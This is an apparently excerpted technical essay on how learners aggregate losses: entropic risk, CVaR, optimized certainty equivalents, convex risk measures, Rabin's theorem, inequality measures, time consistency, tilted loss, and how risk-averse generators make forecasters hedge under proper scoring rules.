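When every loss is doubled, the quadratic mean doubles, as it should, but when 10 is added to every loss, it becomes 12.17 instead of rising by 10 to 12.83. The entropic risk rises by exactly 10 after the addition, but when every loss is doubled, it becomes 7.31 instead of doubling to 6.65.

Such gaps can reverse a choice. A learner who uses the quadratic mean prefers a sure loss of 2.5 to the coin toss. If both options also carry a fee of 10, the learner prefers the toss, because its quadratic mean is 12.17, which is less than 12.5. A learner who uses the entropic risk prefers the toss to a sure loss of 3.5, but if all the losses double, it prefers the sure loss of 7. *On the Existence of Certainty Equivalents of Various Relevant Types* (Alcantud and Bosi, 2003) proves that a certainty equivalent is translation equivariant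 exactly when adding the same sure amount to two equally good prospects leaves them equally good. Under some technical conditions, positive homogeneity likewise means that multiplying all the amounts by the same number never changes a ranking.

The entropic risk more than doubles because the doubled loss acts like two tosses that always land the same way. Two independent tosses of 0 or 4 have an entropic risk of 6.65. The doubled loss has an entropic risk 0.66 higher because both losses depend on the same coin.

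CVaR isn't a quasi-arithmetic mean, so it can pass both tests without being the average, but it violates independence. A learner who wants both independence and translation equivariance can use only the entropic risk or the average. The exponential also appears when the learner is unsure of the probabilities. *Entropy coherent and entropy convex measures of risk* starts from measures that combine a transformation of the losses with a set of possible distributions. Requiring translation invariance then yields the entropic family.

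### Anchoring the curve

Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle found a way to keep a curved function and still have translation equivariance. They introduced the optimized certainty equivalent in 1986 and connected it with modern risk measures two decades later, in *An Old‐New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (2007). For an uncertain loss L it is

OCE(L) = the minimum, over all anchors a, of a + E[φ(L − a)]

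where φ is a convex function that never decreases, with φ(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero. (If φ has a kink at zero, 1 must lie between the slopes on the two sides.) In the version for income, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz interpret the anchor as an amount that the decision maker consumes today. With losses, we can think of a learner who pays a now and then faces what remains, with φ determining how bad the remainder is.

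If every loss rises by c, the learner can raise the anchor a by c as well. The differences L − a stay the same, and the total rises by exactly c. A quasi-arithmetic mean has no anchor to adjust because it always measures losses from zero.

The optimized certainty equivalent is also never below the average loss. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so φ(z) ≥ z, and therefore a + E[φ(L − a)] ≥ a + E[L − a] = E[L] for every anchor a. Lee and colleagues use the same fact to rewrite the measure as the average loss plus a penalty for deviating from the best anchor.

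Different choices of φ give familiar measures. With φ(z) = z the anchor cancels and the result is the average. With φ(z) = max(z, 0)/q it is the CVaR of the worst fraction q. With φ(z) = (exp(tz) − 1)/t, one sets the derivative with respect to a to zero and gets

exp(−ta) · E[exp(tL)] = 1, so a = (1/t) ln E[exp(tL)]

At this anchor the average of φ is zero, so the minimum is a itself, which is the entropic risk. The ordinary and optimized certainty equivalents coincide only in this exponential case and in the linear case, because the optimized one is always translation equivariant, and an ordinary one is translation equivariant only if its function is exponential or linear.

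The average plus a multiple of the variance breaks the condition that φ never decreases. The function φ(z) = z + ½z² gives the average plus half the variance, but it decreases for z below −1, so it penalizes a loss for being too far below the anchor. For an even chance of losing 0 or 8, the result is 4 + 8 = 12, which is worse than losing 8 for certain. If φ instead stays flat at −½ for z below −1, as in Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's version for income, the result is 7.5.

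Translation equivariance holds for every φ, but positive homogeneity does not. If we multiply the losses by λ and write the anchor as λb, the measure becomes

λ · ( the minimum, over all b, of b + E[φ(λ(L − b))/λ] )

OCE(λL) equals λ · OCE(L) if φ(λz) = λφ(z) for every positive λ, so φ is a straight line on each side of zero. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, cite Ben-Tal and Teboulle's theorem for the converse. According to the theorem, the coherent OCEs that are strictly risk averse and always finite are exactly those whose φ has a constant slope below 1 to the left of zero and a constant slope above 1 to the right.

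These measures form a small family. If the slopes are β on the left and α on the right, a little algebra turns the measure into

β × average + (1 − β) × CVaR of the worst fraction (1 − β)/(α − β)

If φ has slopes of ½ and 1½, for example, the measure is half the average loss plus half the CVaR of the worst half, which is 3 for the toss between 0 and 4. A spectral measure with several different weights, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, is coherent but cannot be written with a φ of this kind.

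Whether φ has a kink at zero also determines how a learner treats small stakes. If φ is smooth there, it is almost a straight line for small losses, so the learner is almost risk neutral about them. At a tilt of 1, the entropic risk of an even chance of losing 0 or 0.04 is 0.0202, barely above the average of 0.02. The CVaR of the worst half is 0.04, twice the average, and the ratio is the same for the toss between 0 and 4.

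Like the choice of generator, the choice of φ hardly matters if each loss is either 0 or 1. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, proves that the classifier with the lowest error rate then minimizes every optimized certainty equivalent, though some φ give classifiers with different error rates the same value. For example, classifiers with error rates of 60% and 90% both have a CVaR of 1 over the worst half of their losses.

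### Convex risk measures

The entropic risk satisfies every coherence axiom except positive homogeneity and subadditivity, and it breaks these two for the same reason. The doubled toss, at 7.31, is riskier than twice the original toss. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, made room for such measures by replacing the two axioms with a weaker one, convexity:

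R(wX + (1 − w)Y) ≤ w R(X) + (1 − w) R(Y) for every w between 0 and 1

The risk of a mixture of two positions must not exceed the weighted average of their risks. Diversification therefore still helps, but doubling a position may more than double its risk. Every optimized certainty equivalent is a convex risk measure in this sense.

Föllmer and Schied also extended the representation theorem. Where a coherent measure counts every distribution in its set fully, a convex measure considers all distributions but subtracts a penalty for implausible ones:

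R(X) = the maximum, over all Q, of E_Q[X] − penalty(Q)

For the entropic risk with tilt t, the penalty is 1/t times the relative entropy, which is the average under Q of the logarithm of Q's probabilities divided by the original ones. With the coin toss and a tilt of 1, the maximizing Q gives the loss of 4 a probability of 98.2%. The expected loss under Q is then 3.93 and the penalty is 0.60, so the risk is 3.33. After the losses are doubled, the expected loss is 8.00 but the penalty is only 0.69, so the risk is 7.31. The stakes have doubled while the penalty has hardly changed, so the learner becomes more pessimistic.

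Convex measures thus lie between the two theories, and the entropic risk belongs to both. It is the certainty equivalent of an expected utility learner who knows the odds, and also the judgment of a learner with linear losses who doubts them. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, Föllmer and Weber link classical risk aversion to the curvature of the utility, and what they call model risk aversion to the convexity of the risk measure. As with CVaR, we can't tell from the formula alone which of the two attitudes a learner has.

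### Which changes should make no difference?

A learner can make the same choices in any currency without positive homogeneity, by converting the tilt together with the losses. A tilt is a number per unit of loss, so a tilt of 1 per dollar is 0.01 for each cent. Similarly, for log loss, a tilt of 1 with natural logarithms equals a tilt of 0.69 with logarithms to base 2. The usual argument for positive homogeneity, that converting dollars into yen should convert the risk at the same rate, therefore shows only that the tilt has to change with the unit. Positive homogeneity is the stronger requirement that a learner have the same attitude to a gamble when its stakes really double, and that needs a separate justification.

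Forgetting the conversion changes the attitude. For a yes-or-no event, Glenn Brier's original score is twice the squared difference that many people now call the Brier score. At a tilt of 1, an even chance of the best and the worst score is as bad as a certain score of 62% of the worst under the modern convention, and 72% under the original one. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues note that one can compare aggregations only after fixing the loss, because a generator's shape above 1 is irrelevant to a score that stays between 0 and 1. The power generators avoid the problem because their exponent has no unit.

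Translation equivariance is natural for money. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (Hamel, 2018) defines a monetary risk measure as one that expresses risk in units of a reference instrument such as a currency. Losses and the capital held against them are then in the same units, so capital can offset losses. Money also has no natural zero. A household can measure a loss from its wealth this morning or from its wealth last year, and a translation-equivariant summary gives the same ranking in both cases.

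Log loss has a natural zero, because a loss of 0 always means that the forecaster gave the actual outcome 100%. A loss of 0.69 always means 50%. A learner can therefore reasonably have an attitude to particular sizes of loss, for instance that giving 1% to what happened is a disaster. This is a point in favour of expected utility.

Yet constants can enter log loss too. Suppose predictor C has losses of 1 and 3 in two rounds, and predictor D has 2.2 in both. D has the lower quadratic mean, 2.2 against 2.24. Now suppose each forecast must also cover the toss of an unrelated fair coin. Both predictors give each side 50%, which adds 0.69 to every loss, and C now has the lower quadratic mean, 2.87 against 2.89. This reversal is hard to defend, because the coin has nothing to do with who forecasts better. It can't happen with the entropic risk or CVaR.

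When forecasters announce a probability density for a continuous quantity such as rainfall, the log loss no longer has a natural zero. Changing the unit from metres to centimetres adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to every loss. The loss can also be negative, and the square is not an increasing function on negative numbers. Translation equivariance is therefore close to indispensable here.

Translation equivariance also conflicts with economists' usual assumption that people become more willing to take a given risk as they get richer. A larger loss leaves a person poorer, so under this assumption the coefficient u″/u′ should rise with the loss. For the square, it equals 1/x and therefore falls. The coefficient does rise for the generator −ln(1 − x), where x is the share of wealth lost, which corresponds to the logarithmic utility of wealth that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. A household that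 rejects translation equivariance for this reason therefore wouldn't choose the quadratic mean.

The question of which scale to start from arises even within expected utility theory. *Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) defines risk aversion from preferences alone and finds that this definition agrees with the Arrow-Pratt one only on an appropriate scale, which in general isn't money.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

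In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin argued that a curved utility can't explain why people avoid risks with small stakes. The theorem concerns utility of wealth, but it is easy to restate for losses. Suppose that a learner, whatever it has lost already, turns down a coin toss that would either add 100 dollars to its loss or take 110 off. For every x this means

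u(x + 100) − u(x) ≥ u(x) − u(x − 110)

The average slope of u over the 100 dollars above x is then at least 1.1 times its average slope over the 110 dollars below x. Because u is convex, its slope at x + 100 is at least 1.1 times its slope at x − 110. The slope therefore grows by at least 10% with every additional 210 dollars of loss, and after a loss of 10,000 dollars it is more than 80 times its initial value.

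With an exponential generator, we can calculate the consequences exactly. A learner who only just turns down the small toss has a tilt of about 0.00091 per dollar, and also turns down every coin toss that risks 770 dollars, however much it might win. The exponential of 0.00091 × 770 is above 2, so the losing side alone puts the average above 1, and the winning side can't lower it because an exponential is never negative. Rabin's own example covers all concave utilities. A person who always turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110 must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 or winning any sum.

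The theorem assumes that the learner turns down the small toss whatever it has lost. This is close to translation equivariance, so the theorem applies fully to the entropic risk. It applies only partly to the square, because under the square the learner turns down the toss only while its loss so far is below 1,105 dollars.

A coherent measure seems to allow aversion to small bets without absurd aversion to large ones. Suppose a learner gives a total weight of 0.55 to the worse half of cases and 0.45 to the better half. It turns down an even chance of losing 100 or winning 110, because 0.55 × 100 is more than 0.45 × 110. But it accepts an even chance of losing 1,000 or winning 1,250, because positive homogeneity means that the required win is always about 1.22 times the possible loss.

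The advantage is smaller if the learner carries other risks. Suppose the learner already faces an even chance of losing 10,000 dollars for an unrelated reason. The worse half of cases is then the half with that loss, and within each half the small toss is as likely to win as to lose. The toss therefore lowers the learner's risk by 5 dollars, its average gain, and the learner accepts it. Since almost everyone carries some other risk, the measure doesn't explain much everyday caution either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to general theories outside expected utility.

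Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, a different paper with the same main title, describes a reply by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj. They argue that the problem affects utility defined on total wealth but not utility defined on income, which starts from zero with each decision. Critics answer that defining utility on income already departs from expected utility theory. But when a learner aggregates losses by applying u to each round's loss separately, every round starts from zero by definition.

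The theorem matters for a generator mainly when the losses have a wide range. At a tilt of 1, the entropic risk of an even chance of losing 0 or 0.1 is 0.051, which is nearly the average. For an even chance of losing 0 or 20 it is 19.3, so the learner treats the bad outcome as almost certain. Log loss reaches 20 if a forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability of two in a billion, while the modern Brier score never exceeds 1 and so stays out of the range where the curve becomes extreme. Someone can avoid Rabin's absurdities by choosing a tilt with the full range of the loss in mind, but not by inferring a convex u from ordinary caution over small stakes.

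### What the choice costs a learner

The behaviour of φ at large losses also determines how much data some learners need. Mortensen and Talebi study reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards, and must use samples to learn where each action leads. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so the discounted total is at most H = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. At every step, the agent applies an optimized certainty equivalent to the value of everything that follows.

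They calculate how many samples are enough to find a nearly optimal way of acting. The number grows with the square of φ(H), the penalty for falling short by the largest possible amount. For the CVaR of the worst fraction q, φ(H) is H/q, so the bound grows as a power of the horizon. For the entropic risk, φ(H) is (exp(tH) − 1)/t, so the bound grows exponentially. With a tilt of t = 1, doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 multiplies the exponential part of the bound by nearly half a billion, while the bound for CVaR rises 64-fold. Earlier work had proved that the number of samples needed for the entropic risk must grow exponentially with the horizon, so this growth isn't only a weakness of the method.

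For CVaR, the number of samples has to grow as 1/q², where q is the fraction of worst outcomes the learner cares about. A learner who cares about the worst 1% therefore needs about 25 times as many samples as one who cares about the worst 5%. No number of samples is enough for a learner who cares only about the single worst outcome. Suppose an action leads to a good state with a probability of either 100% or 99.99%. The worst outcomes are very different, but even in the second case, a thousand samples will all show the good state about 90% of the time.

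A learner that prefers the entropic risk can avoid the exponential growth by making the tilt t proportional to 1/H, which keeps tH fixed. It then becomes less averse to the same gamble whenever the horizon H lengthens.

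## Is it an attitude to chance or to uneven losses across rounds?

A learner choosing between gambles doesn't yet know what it will lose, but the generator also changes how a learner ranks losses it already knows. For example, the losses (0, 8) and (4, 4) over two rounds both total 8, so a learner that cares only about the total is indifferent between them, even if it applies a curved utility to that total. With the generator u(x) = x², however, the quasi-sums are 8 and 5.66 respectively, so the learner prefers (4, 4). With the square root, they are 8 and 16, so it prefers (0, 8).

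Nothing in this comparison is uncertain, so the preference can't be a dislike of risk. Squaring the losses favors even losses across rounds, and taking their square root favors uneven ones.

### A curve on the total and a curve on each round

One can apply a curve U to the total loss, U(x₁ + … + xₙ), or apply a curve u to each round's loss and add the results, u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ). These formulas also give different results when the losses are uncertain, as in a comparison of two gambles over two rounds. In the first, one coin toss settles both rounds, so the learner loses either 0 in each or 4 in each. In the second, the toss only decides which round has a loss of 4, and the other round has none.

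| What the coin decides | Possible losses | Average of the squared total | Average sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rounds together | (0, 0) or (4, 4) | 32 | 16 |
| Which round has the loss | (0, 4) or (4, 0) | 16 | 16 |

A learner who squares the total prefers the toss that only decides which round has the loss, because the total is then 4 for certain. A learner who squares each round is indifferent, because each round has an even chance of 0 or 4 in both cases. So a curve applied to each round does not capture the risk, which banks and insurers fear, that everything goes wrong together. *Introduction to inequality and risk* (Gajdos and Weymark, 2012) describes the same rearrangement for pairs such as income and health. It moves probability to the cases where both are low or both are high, which raises their correlation without changing either variable's own odds.

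### Drawing one round at random

We can turn unevenness back into risk by drawing one round at random, with equal chances, and judging the loss in that round as a gamble. The list (0, 8) then becomes an even chance of losing 0 or 8, the list (4, 4) becomes a sure loss of 4, and the average of u over a list becomes an expected utility.

Economists know this device from the theory of justice. According to *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001), William Vickrey in 1945 and John Harsanyi in 1953 independently proposed judging an income distribution from the position of an observer who knows all the incomes but not which one is their own. If the observer has an equal chance of being each person and follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, they rank distributions by the average utility of income.

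Mongin divides the argument for equal chances into two steps, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal probabilities, and finds neither logically compelling. The second step is especially easy to attack, since not knowing who one will be is no evidence that all positions are equally likely. Mongin therefore also works out a version in which observers have their own, possibly unequal, probabilities. For a list of losses, this would allow a judge who expects tomorrow to resemble last week to give last week's rounds a greater chance of being drawn.

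Whether the draw makes sense depends on who bears the losses. If each of a weather service's forecasts serves a different traveller, a traveller who doesn't know the date of the journey faces a lottery over days. A company that pays for all its own forecasting errors faces no such lottery and has little reason to mind whether a given total came from one day or ten. Mongin also objects that Vickrey's version assumes everyone has the same attitude to risk. The assumption is harmless for a single learner, but the objection applies when the losses fall on different people.

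The same doubt applies to coherent risk measures. The CVaR of the worst half is 8 for (0, 8) and 4 for (4, 4), so a learner who applies it to past losses is also judging how uneven they are.

### Atkinson's measure of inequality

The formal overlap between inequality and risk goes back to the September 1970 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, which published a paper by Anthony Atkinson on inequality and one by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz on risk. Gajdos and Weymark show that both papers use the same mathematics. In the study of inequality, going from (0, 8) to (4, 4) is called an equalizing transfer. If each list is a lottery instead, going from (4, 4) to (0, 8) is a mean-preserving spread, which makes a gamble riskier without changing its average. A concave utility represents risk aversion if the numbers are possible outcomes and inequality aversion if they are people's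 incomes.

Atkinson's measure starts from the equally distributed equivalent income, the income that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021) describes this income as a power mean with exponent 1 − ε, where ε is the judge's aversion to inequality, and the measure as the proportion by which the equivalent income falls short of the average. With ε = ½, incomes of 10 and 40 have an equivalent of 22.5 and an average of 25, so the measure is 10%, meaning the judge would give up a tenth of all income to have the rest shared equally.

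The quadratic mean of a list of losses is its equally distributed equivalent loss. For the list (0, 8) it is 5.66, so the learner would accept a loss of 5.66 in both rounds, a total of 11.3 instead of 8, to avoid the unevenness. Atkinson also asked how much money one would accept losing in a transfer from a richer to a poorer person. Similarly, a learner with the square as generator will raise a loss of 2 by almost two small units to lower a loss of 4 by one.

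If equalizing transfers lead from one list of losses to another, every convex generator ranks the more equal list as better. Often no such transfers exist. The lists (0, 4, 4, 4) and (2, 2, 2, 6) both have a sum of 12 and a sum of squares of 48. A power between 1 and 2 ranks (2, 2, 2, 6) as better, and a power above 2 ranks (0, 4, 4, 4) as better. So aversion to uneven losses doesn't determine a ranking without a choice of curve. Atkinson likewise found that the ranking of countries by inequality changed substantially with the inequality-aversion parameter ε.

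### Judging each round or judging the total

Now suppose an independent coin toss in each of two rounds decides whether the loss is 0 or 4. The total is 0 with probability ¼, 4 with probability ½ and 8 with probability ¼. The learner can value one round and double the result, or value the total directly.

| Summary | One round, doubled | Total of two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 4 |
| Quadratic mean | 5.66 | 4.90 |
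| CVaR of the worst half | 8 | 6 |
| Entropic risk, tilt 1 | 6.65 | 6.65 |

Under the quadratic mean and CVaR, the total loss over two rounds is less bad than the sum of the rounds' separate values, because a good round often offsets a bad one. The gap widens with more rounds. For 100 rounds, the total has a quadratic mean of 201 and a CVaR of about 216, while the single-round values add up to 283 and 400, respectively.

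For the entropic risk, both methods give 332.5. The drawback of this consistency is that the average total is only 200, and the probability of losing 332.5 or more is about one in a trillion. An entropic learner makes no allowance for independent losses evening out.

The entropic risk is additive because, when X and Y are independent, the mean of exp(t(X + Y)) is the mean of exp(tX) times the mean of exp(tY), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. In *Monotone additive statistics*, Xiaosheng Mu, Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz consider summaries of bounded uncertain quantities that depend only on the probabilities, return a sure amount unchanged, never fall when the losses get worse, and add up when independent quantities are summed. They prove that every such summary is a weighted average of entropic risks with different tilts. The tilts can run from minus infinity,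 which gives the smallest possible loss, through zero, which gives the average, to plus infinity, which gives the largest.

A weighted average of entropic risks can be risk-averse for some losses and risk-seeking for others, which a single tilt cannot. Suppose a learner uses half the entropic risk at tilt 1 plus half the entropic risk at tilt −1. A 10% chance of losing 10 is then as bad as a sure loss of 3.9, above its average of 1, while a 90% chance of losing 10 is as bad as a sure loss of 6.1, below its average of 9. This learner buys insurance against an unlikely loss and gambles to avoid a likely one, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did. These preferences violate independence, but this particular average still satisfies a weaker condition called betweenness, under which a random choice between two equally bad prospects is as bad as either of them.

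Without additivity, judging each round separately can lead to a worse total loss. Suppose a learner judges each round by its quadratic mean. In one round it can take a sure loss of 2.5 or an even chance of 0 or 4, and it takes the sure loss because the toss has a quadratic mean of 2.83. In another round it can take a sure loss of 12.3 or an even chance of 10 or 14, and it takes the toss, which has a quadratic mean of 12.17. Its total is 12.5 or 16.5 with equal chances. The opposite choice in both rounds would have given a total of 12.3 or 16.3 with the same odds.

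*Monotone additive statistics* proves a general result of this kind for an organization whose members decide independently. The members are sure to avoid a total that is worse at every quantile than another they could have reached if and only if they all use the same monotone additive summary. This is a strong argument against the quadratic mean for a learner who cares about the total. A learner who cares about the separate rounds can reply that the sure 2.5 was worth having for its own sake.

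### Consistency over time

The difference between assessing losses round by round and assessing their total also appears when a learner revises its assessment as results come in. A summary is time consistent if today's value of an uncertain loss equals today's value of the assessment the learner will make tomorrow.

CVaR fails this test on the two coin tosses. After a first-round loss of 0, the CVaR of the total is 4, and after a loss of 4 it is 8. The CVaR of an even chance of 4 or 8 is 8, but the CVaR of the total computed before either toss is 6. The quadratic mean passes, because its value for the total after the first round is 2.83 or 6.32, and the quadratic mean of these two values is 4.90, which matches the table. So a summary can be time consistent without being additive.

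Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, consider summaries that depend only on the probabilities of the losses, return sure amounts unchanged and rise strictly when losses get worse. They show that, under some continuity conditions, such a summary is time consistent exactly when it is the certainty equivalent u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for some increasing u. De Finetti's formula is the same, but with associativity as the assumption instead of time consistency. Adding translation equivariance leaves only the entropic risk, with the average and the worst possible loss as special cases. Of these, only the average and the worst loss are coherent. The half-and-half mixture of entropic risks at tilts 1 and −1 is additive but not time consistent, because it is not itself an entropic risk.

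In outline, the proof that only the entropic risk is left starts with a coin toss that adds or removes a tiny amount. The sure amount that the learner finds as bad as this toss matches the entropic risk at some tilt. By translation equivariance, the toss has the same value whatever the learner has already lost. A long series of these tosses, stopped at the right moment, can approximate any uncertain loss as closely as we like, and time consistency lets us value the series by working backward one toss at a time. The learner's attitude to the tiny toss therefore determines its attitude to every other uncertain loss.

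Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that this happens even with two periods. They trace it to the assumption that the value depends only on the final probabilities, not on when the learner finds out the results. If the value may depend on timing, one can apply CVaR in stages, taking today's CVaR of tomorrow's CVaR, which is time consistent by construction. The two coin tosses then have a value of 8 if the results arrive on separate days and 6 if they arrive together. That may suit a bank, which has to hold capital in the meantime, but it is odd for a forecaster whose score someone will read only once, at the end of the year.

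### The dispute over associativity

The quasi-sum gets its form mainly from associativity, the contested axiom that how losses are grouped doesn't affect their total. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues write that their proof relies mostly on this axiom. A learner who accepts it can keep a single running total instead of the full history of losses.

Discounting breaks the associativity axiom. Suppose each round halves the weight of everything before it. Losses of (4, 4, 4) then total 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. But if the last two losses are combined first, they total 6, and adding the first loss gives 2 + 6 = 8. The totals differ because the pair counts as a single round, so the first loss is halved once instead of twice. A discounting learner can fix this by recording how many rounds each subtotal covers, but it then needs two numbers where the quasi-sum needs one. Discounting satisfies all the other axioms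 of Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues.

Worst-window regret, which researchers call adaptive regret, departs further from the quasi-sum. It measures how far the learner fell behind the best expert in its worst stretch of rounds of a fixed length. The simplest version is the largest total loss in any two successive rounds, which is 6 for (0, 3, 3, 0) and 3 for (3, 0, 0, 3). Each half of either list has a total loss of 3, so no rule for combining the halves' values can give both answers. This measure also isn't strictly increasing, because slightly raising a loss outside the worst window doesn't change the result.

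People have good reasons for both summaries. Old losses are weak evidence about a learner that has since improved, and in a changing environment a long run of good rounds can hide a recent collapse. Three failures in a row may also do more harm than three spread over a year, and a quasi-sum can't express this because it ignores the order of the losses. The axiom is convincing for losses that accumulate, such as the length of a compressed file, but much less so when the score is used to predict the next round.

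### A running total for coherent risk

Dropping associativity would allow running totals similar to CVaR, but nobody seems to have worked out axioms for them. Coherent risk measures such as CVaR are idempotent, meaning that they return c when every loss is c, while a running total of n losses of c should grow with n. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues say that finding axioms for the non-idempotent counterparts of coherent risk measures is an open question, and that an answer would help in online learning.

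Multiplying CVaR by the number of rounds gives a total loss that can rise after perfect predictions. If CVaR averages the worst half of the losses, the losses (4, 4) have a CVaR of 4 and a total of 8. After two perfect rounds, the list is (4, 4, 0, 0). Its CVaR is still 4, so the total rises to 16. Summing a fixed number of the worst losses avoids this problem, but it ignores all the other losses, however many there are.

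Quasi-sums of powers with exponent at least 1 satisfy monotonicity, subadditivity and positive homogeneity, three of the four coherence axioms. The fourth, translation equivariance, can't hold as stated. The natural substitute is to require that adding c to each of n losses raises the total by nc, and the plain sum is the only quasi-sum that does this.

*The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work. It gives axioms for regret, defined as a measure of distaste for an uncertain loss and unrelated to regret in prediction with expert advice. Regret must be convex, zero for a loss that is certain to be zero, and above the average for every other loss, and it must satisfy a technical continuity condition. The regret of a sure loss can differ from the loss itself. For example, if regret is twice the average of the positive part of the loss,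 a sure loss of 4 has a regret of 8. With this regret, minimizing the anchor plus the regret of what remains gives the CVaR of the worst half, as in the optimized certainty equivalent. But the axioms cover only a single uncertain loss and give no rule for extending a total from one round to the next, so the question about running totals is still open.

### Tilted loss, one example at a time

Idempotence also causes a practical problem. Computers often train a model on a stream of data, adjusting it after each example and then moving on. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that the tilted loss, which is the entropic risk of the training losses, then loses its tilt. With a single example, the formula becomes

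(1/t) · ln( exp(t × loss) ) = loss

whatever the value of t. A certainty equivalent returns a sure loss unchanged, and one example on its own is a sure loss.

The example weights show the same effect. The tilted loss weights each example in a batch by exp(t × loss), divided by the sum of these exponentials over the batch. At a tilt of 0.5, losses of 0.1 and 10 in a batch of two get weights of 0.7% and 99.3%. If the same two examples are processed one at a time, each gets a weight of 100%, as in ordinary training.

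Yıldırım and colleagues propose dropping the logarithm and minimizing exp(t × loss)/t. Each example's weight is then exp(t × loss) with no divisor, so it doesn't cancel out when examples arrive one at a time. On a fixed data set, the same model is still best because the logarithm is an increasing function. Apart from a constant, the new objective is the exponential generator summed over rounds. It works on a stream because it applies a curve to each round's loss separately, which doesn't require a gamble over several possible losses.

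In one test on simulated data, 90% of the points lay close to a line and 10% lay close to a parallel line four units higher. An outlier has a squared error of about 16 from the correct line, so a tilt of −0.5 cuts its weight to about 0.0003, and the fitted lines followed the majority. At a tilt of +0.5 the weight is about 3,000, and the fitted lines ended up between the two groups. Weights this large can make training unstable, so Yıldırım and colleagues reduced the step size a hundredfold.

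In the other test, the goal was to detect the rare points. A tilt of +0.2 detected more of them but also gave more false alarms, while a tilt of −0.2 missed about half. In both tests, Yıldırım and colleagues knew beforehand whether the unusual points were errors or targets, and they leave how to choose the tilt from the data to future work.

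## What a curved generator does to an honest forecast

So far the generator has only ranked or weighted predictions that a learner had already made, but a forecaster who knows the generator in advance can adapt the prediction to it. A loss is proper if forecasters always minimize their expected loss by announcing the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes rain is 90% likely minimizes it by announcing 90%. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper. Economists call these losses proper scoring rules and usually reverse the sign, so that a higher score is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play".

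### The best report

Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and q the one it reports. Its log loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the expected transformed loss is

p · u(−ln q) + (1 − p) · u(−ln(1 − q))

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero and rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) · u′(−ln q) / u′(−ln(1 − q))

The left side is the odds of the report, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of the belief, which are 9 to 1 for a belief of 90%. Under the plain sum, the slope u′ is 1 everywhere, so the two odds are equal and the forecaster reports p honestly.

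Suppose p is above 50%. The best q is also above 50%, because otherwise swapping it for 1 − q would put the smaller loss on the more likely outcome. So the loss is smaller if the event happens than if it doesn't. A strictly convex generator has a lower slope at the smaller loss, so the last factor is below 1 and the forecaster hedges, reporting lower odds than it believes. With a strictly concave generator the factor is above 1, and the forecaster overstates its confidence.

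Under the exponential generator with tilt t, the two slopes are the same powers that weight training examples, q^(−t) and (1 − q)^(−t), and the equation simplifies to

odds of the report = (odds of the belief)^(1/(1 + t))

At a tilt of 1, a forecaster with a 90% belief, or odds of 9, reports odds of 3, which is 75%. At a tilt of −0.5, the reported odds are 81, or 98.8%. The loss that Zhang and Sabuncu use to handle wrong labels has a tilt of −0.7 in its usual form, which turns 90% into 99.9%. As the tilt approaches −1, the exponent on the odds grows without limit and the report approaches 100%. At −1, the transformed loss is 1 − q, and a forecaster with any belief above 50% minimizes expected loss by reporting q = 1.

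The square has no such formula, but one can solve its equation numerically.

| Belief | Report at tilt −0.5 | Report under the plain sum | Report at tilt 1 | Report under the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 60% | 55% | 54% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 90% | 75% | 71% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99% | 91% | 87% |

If a forecaster believes an event is 90% likely and the generator is the square, reporting 71% instead of 90% raises the expected log loss from 0.33 to 0.43 but lowers the expected square of the log loss from 0.54 to 0.26. The forecaster accepts a higher average loss to reduce the large loss that occurs if the event doesn't happen.

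*Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) proves that risk-averse forecasters hedge under a wide class of proper scoring rules. With two outcomes, a risk-averse forecaster always reports a probability between their belief and 50%, and greater risk aversion moves the report closer to 50%.

### More outcomes and unrelated questions

With more than two outcomes and an exponential generator, the forecaster raises every believed probability to the power 1/(1 + t) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This always shrinks the ratio between a larger and a smaller probability, but it doesn't necessarily move each probability toward an equal share. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give the example of beliefs of 30%, 5% and 65%. At a tilt of 1, the reports are 35%, 14% and 51%, so the 30% rises past one third.

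The report therefore depends on how one divides the question into outcomes. A forecaster who thinks three outcomes are equally likely reports one third for each. At a tilt of 1, the same forecaster reports 41% for the first outcome when asked only whether it will occur.

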